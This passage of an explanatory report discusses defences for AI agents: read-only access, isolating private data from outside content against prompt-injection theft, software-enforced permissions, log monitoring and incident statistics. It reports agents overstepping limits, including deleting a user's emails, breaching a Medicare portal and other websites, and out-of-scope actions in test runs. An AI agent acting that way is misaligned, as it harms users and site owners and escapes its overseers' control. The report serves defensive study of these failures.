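The simplest remedy is to give an agent permission to read but not to change anything. Yue's agent only needed to read her emails to suggest deletions, and with read-only permission it could not have deleted any, even if it had lost all its instructions. Yue would then have had to delete the emails herself or grant a further permission after seeing the suggestions.

Read-only access is much less effective at protecting privacy. An agent that can read all of someone's mail and open web pages can disclose the mail in a query. The Medicare agent's task involved only reading, but an ordinary web request can change things on a faulty server. A list of approved websites might not have stopped the agent either, since the portal was a legitimate source of public statistics. For training, developers could use saved copies of websites, as Xie and colleagues did when they tested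 search with old and new copies of Wikipedia. This would prevent damage to the original sites, but the agent wouldn't learn to handle live ones.

### Keeping private data apart from outside content

An attacker can steal data by prompt injection only if an agent reads the attacker's text, has access to private data and can send that data out. A developer can block the theft by removing any one of these conditions. In the flight example, one agent could read the booking and pass only the airline and ticket type to a second agent, which would search the web without knowing who the traveller is. An attacker who took control of the second agent through a web page would find little private data to steal.

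This separation is harder with email, because an inbox contains both private messages and text from strangers. Either the agent must be unable to send anything, or the user must approve each outgoing message after seeing its content and recipient. People tire of approving familiar requests, so approval works best when outgoing messages are rare. Separation also doesn't prevent harm inside the account. In the competition scenario with the contract deadline, the agent only marked an email as read, and no data had to leave the inbox.

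### Permissions enforced outside the model

An instruction in a prompt works only if the model retains and follows it. Software outside the model can instead enforce permissions by checking each tool call against a set of rules and refusing any call that breaks them, regardless of what the model has read or retained. Zhang and colleagues describe three approaches that other researchers have proposed: restricting the available tools, tying each instruction to a defined scope, and requiring the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. Their own experiment left out such controls, so it shows why they are needed but not how well they work.

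How well these controls work depends on their rules. Users express most limits in ordinary language, so a request like "tidy up my inbox" has to be translated into permissions. A model doing the translation can misread the request just as the agent could. Even accurate rules can't stop an agent from doing more than the user wanted with the access it needs for the job.

A clarifying question can help here if the agent asks it before the software sets the permissions. "Should I only suggest deletions, or also carry them out?" is easy to answer, and the software can turn the answer into a rule that survives compaction. Checking the rules at every call also handles permissions the user has withdrawn, provided the software cancels any jobs the agent has already started. These checks won't stop an agent from trusting a false document it was allowed to read, which is a large part of the problem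 in *CoSec*.

### Logs and alarms

Many agents show a record of their tool calls, which could reveal an attack that the final reply conceals. Dziemian and colleagues consider both these records and a model's written reasoning too long and complicated for people to check effectively. Yue could follow the deletions as they happened, but most users of an agent that works in the background won't be watching.

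Logs are more useful when software searches them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing old records, almost two months too late to prevent it. Kwon told the parliamentary hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unintended way. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, a large improvement on 83 days. However, an alarm that goes off after the agent has entered a server can limit the damage but not prevent the intrusion.

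### Incidents without a count of ordinary runs

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how likely it is, because hardly anyone counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Yue's case became well known partly because she works on AI safety. Thousands of other people may have connected an agent to their email without trouble, or lost messages without noticing.

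The totals that companies have released don't fill this gap. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it reviewed billions of runs. Dividing one number by the other would give a misleading incident rate, because one organisation may have had several incidents and many of the runs may never have accessed an outside system. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites. That finding doesn't cover other countries, and Information Age notes that Anthropic's agents have broken into other organisations' websites.

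Controlled tests do include runs without incident. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 test runs (8%), according to Scientific American. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, so the average is a poor guide to the other six models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and its tests weren't a sample of ordinary work.

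Incident reports probably also understate unauthorised reading compared with unauthorised changes. A deleted email leaves a gap its owner may notice, but a file looks the same after an agent has read it. The Australian agency didn't know about the intrusion until OpenAI wrote to it. Software that enforces permissions could provide better figures because it handles every tool call. Developers could publish how many calls it allowed and refused, and have people check a sample of the allowed calls for actions the rules failed to catch.
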